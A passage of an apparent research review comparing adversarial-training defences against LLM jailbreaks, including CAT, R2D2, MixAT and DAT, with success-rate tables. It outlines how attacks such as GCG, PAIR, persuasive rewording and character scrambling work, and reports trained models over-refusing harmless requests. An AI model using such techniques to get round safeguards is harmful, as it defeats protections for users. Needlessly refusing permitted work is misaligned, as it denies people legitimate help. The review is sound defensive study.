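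With 40 behaviours, each success changes the measured attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. The sample may also be easier to defend than HarmBench as a whole. AutoDAN never succeeded against R2D2 here, but Mazeika and colleagues measured a 17% success rate on 400 behaviours. If the true rate were also 17% for these 40, the chance of 40 failures would be below 0.1%. The difference is likely because the 40 were plain requests, without the passages of context that R2D2 handles badly.

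Training also made the models less useful. On MT-Bench, CAT lowered Mistral's score from 6.7 to 5.8 and Zephyr's from 7.3 to 5.5, slightly below R2D2's 5.7. Phi-3's score fell less, from 8.1 to 7.4 with CAT and 7.5 with CAPO.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) retested CAT on six models with 100 harmful requests, making five attempts with each jailbreak prompt. Training a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 13 to 16 minutes. CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4% on a later version of Mistral and from 71.2% to 20.6% on Qwen2.5 7B. PAIR's success rate on Mistral fell from 56% to 12.2%, a much better result than in the original experiment.

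However, Mistral became much less useful after the training. When Fu and Wang had another model compare the answers with an older OpenAI model's, Mistral's share of wins fell from 91% to 16%, while Qwen's fell only from 91% to 77%. Much of Mistral's robustness may therefore come from general damage to the model. Fu and Wang changed the cut-offs and trained different layers, so the results also show how sensitive CAT is to its settings.

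### What the attacks contribute

To test whether fine-tuning on refusals alone made the models more robust, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but without perturbing the embeddings. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one behaviour in each case. Training with attacks had lowered it by 52.5 points on Gemma.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar control with 400 requests, averaging the verdicts of three judges. They trained Mistral 7B on the same refusals with and without embedding attacks. GCG's success rate was 63.5% before training, 57.5% after training on refusals alone and 19.9% after CAT. For PAIR, the rates were 69.7%, 43.4% and 45.7%, so adding embedding attacks did not improve robustness to PAIR. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 39.5%, only slightly lower than after training on refusals alone.

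The method may not need ten attack steps. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step of size $\epsilon$, and GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, slightly more than with ten steps. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 with ten steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ on Gemma. They measured robustness by the loss that GCG reaches at the end of its search, which is high when the attack fails. A smaller $\beta$, and so a larger margin, made the model more robust but lowered its MMLU score. The paper contradicts itself on $\epsilon$. The main text reports that a larger $\epsilon$ makes the model more robust and less useful, but the appendix reports that raising $\epsilon$ from 0.0125 to 0.1 cut the GCG loss from 14.9 to nearly zero and raised MMLU from 0 to about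 39%. The main Gemma model, trained at $\epsilon=0.1$, does not resolve the contradiction, because it kept an MMLU score of 37.5% while holding GCG to a 17.5% success rate.

Across several of these Gemma models, the loss under embedding attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, with a $p$-value of 0.0075. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that developers could use the embedding attack, which takes less compute, to predict how well a model will withstand GCG. However, that $p$-value fits a sample of only four points, and four versions of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

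Embedding attacks without a size limit still broke every model tested. A defence can look strong merely because it makes gradients useless to an attacker, so it is reassuring that gradients still led to harmful replies here. But the result also means that CAT and CAPO give little protection once somebody has the weights.

### Why robustness might carry over to text

The success against GCG is surprising because the attacks used in training do not include text jailbreaks. A shift of 5% of an embedding's length is normally far too small to turn one token into another, and the embedding attack adds no suffix.

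One possible explanation, which Xhonneux and colleagues did not test, is that the two kinds of attack have similar effects deeper in the model. An embedding attack may shift a prompt's activations away from the harmful side of the refusal direction, as Yu and colleagues found for text jailbreaks. The model would then learn to refuse despite that shift.

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical account based on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompt is a list of $N$ numerical examples $(x_i,y_i)$ that follow a linear rule, and the model must predict the answer for a new $x$. During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, another adversary shifts the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. They prove that the error under the second attack is at most

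$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, so training on embedding shifts limits the harm from input shifts.

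The proof covers a single layer of attention without the usual nonlinearity, a particular starting point for training, and a substitute loss that is never smaller than the real one. It also assumes that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, which is fairly natural because a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its embedding dimension. The task is less like jailbreaking, because the adversary tries to make a numerical prediction wrong rather than elicit a particular reply.

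The bound also does not measure usefulness. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack because its output does not depend on its input, much like a chatbot that refuses everything. The theory shows that robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but does not explain how a language model could become robust and stay useful.

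Fu and Wang also used the bound to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty when the singular values differ widely. On Vicuna 7B, the win rate rose from 37% with CAT to 65% with ER-CAT, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from 46% to 30%. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial losses a fifth of the weight they had in CAT, which by itself could make a model more useful. Varying the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect, so the evidence that the penalty helps is weak.

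### Attacks on hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the model, shifting the activations in its intermediate layers instead of the embeddings. Yu and colleagues compared a published LAT version of Llama 3 8B with their own CAT version. Neither method was clearly better. GCG succeeded 9.1% of the time against LAT and 11.8% against CAT, while PAIR succeeded 20.7% of the time against LAT and 16.1% against CAT.

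ReFAT does not use a gradient search. Every four training steps, it estimates the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. It then removes that direction from the activations of harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. The ReFAT paper reports an average of 2.5 passes per training step, compared with 22 for CAT and 2,572 for R2D2. On Mistral, ReFAT lowered GCG's success rate to 16.6% and PAIR's to 21.8%, less than half of the 45.7% with CAT. Some GCG suffixes still worked by pushing the model into Italian or slang, which were absent from the prompts used to estimate the direction.

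In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) cut the computation per LAT training step by 29.6% on average with two changes. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer, and they generated the attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed.

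The lower-compute method was less robust. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded against it 15% of the time, compared with 2% against full LAT and 8% against CAT. He and colleagues tested models that classify text, for example as spam, and ran GCG for only ten steps, so it remains unknown whether the method would stop jailbreaks of a chatbot.

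## Attacks not used in training and refusals of harmless requests

An attacker can try several kinds of jailbreak and needs only one to work. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the share of behaviours that at least one attack in their set elicited. They retested R2D2 and CAT on Zephyr 7B with 40 HarmBench behaviours. They also tested two methods of their own. One trains only on PAP's persuasive rewordings, and the other, MixAT, combines such rewordings with CAT's embedding shifts. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

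| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| PAP only | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

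R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but only about a third of the PAP attacks. The model trained only on PAP stopped nearly all PAP attacks, but GCG succeeded against it 55% of the time. It also resisted TAP and PAIR, which reword the request as PAP does. For each model, at least one attack still succeeded on 77.5% of the behaviours.

The 70% for CAT is probably a little high. When Dékány and colleagues generated the attacks three times against the same CAT model, the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded ranged from 40% to 70%. MixAT's lead is not due to the choice of the 40 behaviours. When they ran the attacks that need less computation on 240 behaviours, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of them for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

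### How MixAT combines text attacks and embedding shifts

CAT looks for harmful embedding shifts close to the original request. A persuasive rewording can be several times longer and share few words with the request, so its embeddings usually lie far outside that region. MixAT moves the region. The trainer has a language model reword the request $x$ with one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, and then runs CAT's ten-step embedding attack on the result:

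$$\hat x = x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in\mathcal R(x),\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of rewordings. By default, half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from the original requests, because models trained mostly on rewordings can become weaker against plain requests.

A simpler method than MixAT would train on unshifted rewordings and shifted originals separately. Dékány and colleagues compared the two at nine proportions of rewordings, and MixAT had the lower combined success rate at eight of them. Applying the shift to the reworded request therefore seems to help.

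Generating all the attacks in advance against the original model raised the share of behaviours with at least one successful attack from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. This is better evidence than the early experiment by Jain and colleagues for attacking the model as it changes during training.

GCG remained MixAT's main weakness, so Dékány and colleagues replaced 10% of the training prompts with 100-step GCG attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B. But training Zephyr on one H200 processor took 16 hours instead of about two, and the estimated cost rose from $11 to $80.

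Dékány and colleagues needed about 13 A100-hours to train Zephyr with CAT. MixAT without GCG needed about 8 because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760. Their CAT figure is about a tenth of R2D2's 128 hours, but far above the 42 minutes implied by Xhonneux and colleagues' timings.

### Why PAIR's success rate against R2D2 varies so much

In this retest, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 7.5% of the time, no more often than plain requests did. Mazeika and colleagues had measured 48%, and Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 60% on the same published model.

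The choice of behaviours explains little of the difference in rates. HarmBench includes requests that come with passages of context, which R2D2 handles badly, but Xhonneux and colleagues also used just 40 behaviours and reported the highest rate.

The two evaluations also used different judges to guide PAIR's search. Mazeika and colleagues used the open model Mixtral 8x7B to write PAIR's prompts and score the replies. Dékány and colleagues kept Mixtral as the writer but used GPT-4o as the judge, which could change the final prompts PAIR submits. Still, their set-up succeeded on 97.5% of behaviours against undefended Zephyr, and on 87.5% of a sample of harmful XSTest prompts against R2D2.

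Dékány and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 7.5% of the time, but they report only one run, and chance may have had a large effect on the result. PAIR's success rate against the CAT model was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% in three runs with the same settings. The 7.5% is also probably an underestimate, because PAIR prompts written for the CAT model succeeded against R2D2 20% of the time, and replayed prompts are normally less effective than prompts written for the model under attack.

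### DAT: covering more natural prompts

MixAT broadens training with one family of rewordings, but there are many other ways to ask for the same thing. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that putting a request into the past tense or another language can be enough to defeat a trained model. They trace the remaining failures of adversarial training to two sources:

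- The trainer may fail to find the worst shift near a given prompt. CAT's embedding attack addresses this problem.
- The training prompts may cover too little of the range of natural prompts that lead to harmful replies. A better search around the same prompts does not help here.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses the second problem with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't readily produce a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text in any order, so Hu and colleagues give it the opening of a harmful reply and have it fill in a prompt that could have come before.

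They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour. They then ran CAT's embedding attack on these 1,600 prompts during training. They limited the number of attack steps but not the size of the shift in the embeddings, and dropped CAT's cut-offs. They also replaced the utility loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. They made the same changes to their CAT baseline.

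#### The error bound

Let $q(x\mid y)$ be the true distribution of natural prompts $x$ that precede a harmful reply $y$, and $p(x\mid y)$ the diffusion model's version of it. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ and $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case losses when the prompts come from $q$ and $p$. Hu and colleagues assume that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that

$$\mathbb E_y\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\le\eta.$$

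The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They then prove that

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta.$$

If the diffusion model imitates natural prompts well, low loss on its prompts implies low loss on natural ones. But nobody has measured $\eta$, which can easily be large for distributions over long texts. At $\eta=1$ the bound is trivial, because two averages between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$.

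The theorem also doesn't match the actual training. The away loss has no lower limit, so $M$ is finite only if the trainer clips the loss, but Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs. They also kept only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, which changes the distribution. The bound gives a reason to want a good prompt generator, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained model.

#### Results against CAT, LAT and MixAT

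Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, odd capitals and altered characters. The inpainting attack uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. Either attack counts as successful if at least one of its attempts works. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one |
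|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The model trained on diffusion prompts without embedding shifts resisted inpainting but not Best-of-N, and CAT showed the opposite pattern. DAT resisted both much better, which supports the idea that the two sources of failure need separate fixes. When Qwen2.5 14B was trained with DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

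DAT's lead comes almost entirely from inpainting, an attack that generates its prompts by the same method as DAT's training data. Inpainting is therefore not a new kind of attack for DAT, as PAP is for R2D2. On Llama 3, MixAT did better than DAT against both GCG and PAIR. Hu and colleagues do not report tests with past-tense or translated requests, which would have been a fairer check of their argument.

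The result still shows a weakness in CAT and MixAT, because the inpainting prompts are natural text and succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests. More varied training prompts also seem to help. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time when training used one diffusion prompt per behaviour, and 22% of the time when it used 16.

### Giving difficult attacks more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the attacks alone and change how the trainer averages their losses. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the plain average of the losses $L_i$ with a quantity based on

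$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big).$$

This is close to the plain average when $\tau$ is large, but a small $\tau$ puts most of the weight on the attacks with the highest losses. For two attacks with losses of 1 and 3, $\tau=1$ gives the second attack 88% of the weight. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training.

CAT does not train on GCG, but WARDEN still lowered GCG's success rate against CAT from 32.5% to 17.5% on Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAIR, TAP or PAP, the attacks that most often defeat CAT. They acknowledge that reweighting known attacks does not guarantee robustness to very different ones.

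Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr, one version of WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from CAPO's 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

### Refusals that capability tests miss

Standard capability tests would not have shown most of that drop. A chatbot normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that researchers tested safety with the template but ran multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and ARC without it. A model could therefore learn to refuse nearly everything inside the template and still do well on the capability tests. ARC is especially uninformative about refusals because it only compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model cannot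 refuse.

R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly above undefended Zephyr's 60.3%. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the questions inside the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700, while undefended Zephyr refused none. CAT-trained Zephyr was not much better than R2D2, refusing 217, but CAT-trained Mistral refused only 20.

Dékány and colleagues found that adding the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8% but barely changed the scores of CAT, MixAT or undefended Zephyr.

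#### Harmless requests and phrasing

Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote Harmless, a set of 40 everyday requests, such as for a story, a cake recipe or the rules of soccer. They are phrased as commands, like most requests in HarmBench. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. The paper gives 99% for CAT-trained Zephyr, which is impossible with 40 prompts, but Dékány and colleagues measured a similar 97.5%, and 30% for R2D2. Phi-3 answered only 65% after CAT, compared with 90% after CAPO.

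R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse requests partly because of how they are phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely for the same thing. It also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased as polite questions. This helps explain R2D2's reasonable MT-Bench score, because most of that test's questions don't resemble the harmful commands used in training.

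Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased the HarmBench requests politely and tested several models. The attack success rate was 12.5% for R2D2, 15% for CAT-trained Mistral and zero for CAT-trained Zephyr. They noticed that the classifier had missed some harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher.

### Robustness and over-refusal together

XSTest is a harder test than Harmless. Zephyr answered 33.6% of XSTest's safe prompts after training with R2D2, 50.8% with CAT and 74.0% with MixAT, compared with 98.8% for the undefended model. MixAT was also the most robust of the three methods.

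Zephyr is a favourable case. The table compares percentages for CAT and MixAT on all six models that Dékány and colleagues tested.

| Model | At least one attack succeeds: CAT | MixAT | Safe XSTest prompts answered: none | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 70 | 15 | 98.8 | 50.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5 | 25 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
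| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5 | 15 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT was far more robust than CAT on all six models, but it also refused more safe prompts on four of them. On Zephyr, three MixAT training runs with different random seeds scored 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% on XSTest, with almost no change in robustness. This suggests that a developer could train several models and keep the one that refuses the fewest safe prompts.

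MixAT can also make ordinary answers worse. On Qwen2.5 14B, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 7.2 with CAT and 6.2 with MixAT. Developers can reduce these effects after training by scaling down the LoRA matrices. On Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues found that MixAT stayed fairly robust, with little loss of usefulness, when the matrices were scaled to between half and full strength.

### Larger and deployed models

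R2D2's designers trained one 7B model, and Xhonneux and colleagues used CAT and CAPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested DAT on models with 8 and 14 billion. Dékány and colleagues trained the largest model in these experiments, Qwen2.5 32B, with MixAT in just over five hours on two H200s, for about $53. At least one attack succeeded against it on 7.5% of behaviours, so the method does not appear to weaken with size over this range.

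Testing can take more computation than training. Dékány and colleagues estimate that running GCG on 240 behaviours would take six days on one A100 for each 7B model, so they used 40 behaviours instead. Xu and colleagues write that developers must repeat this kind of fine-tuning for every model they want to defend.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness within a model family. Robustness varied much more between families, which they attributed to training data and methods. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat, one of the most robust families, using several rounds of attacks by human testers rather than automated search.

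Outside tests of commercial models can measure robustness but not its cause. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran TAP and PAP against three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. He counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The combined success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1, which he tested with a different attacking model.

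TAP succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests against each of the three models, while PAP succeeded on 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. Resistance to persuasive rewording can therefore vary greatly between versions of a commercial model, as it does between the small models in these experiments.

Franco tested the models only through their public interface, so his results do not show whether Anthropic trained them on optimized attacks. Some of the robustness may come from filters in the interface rather than from training. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2024 that the interfaces for Claude and Gemini included filters that outside researchers could not turn off, so they could not measure the models' own robustness directly.
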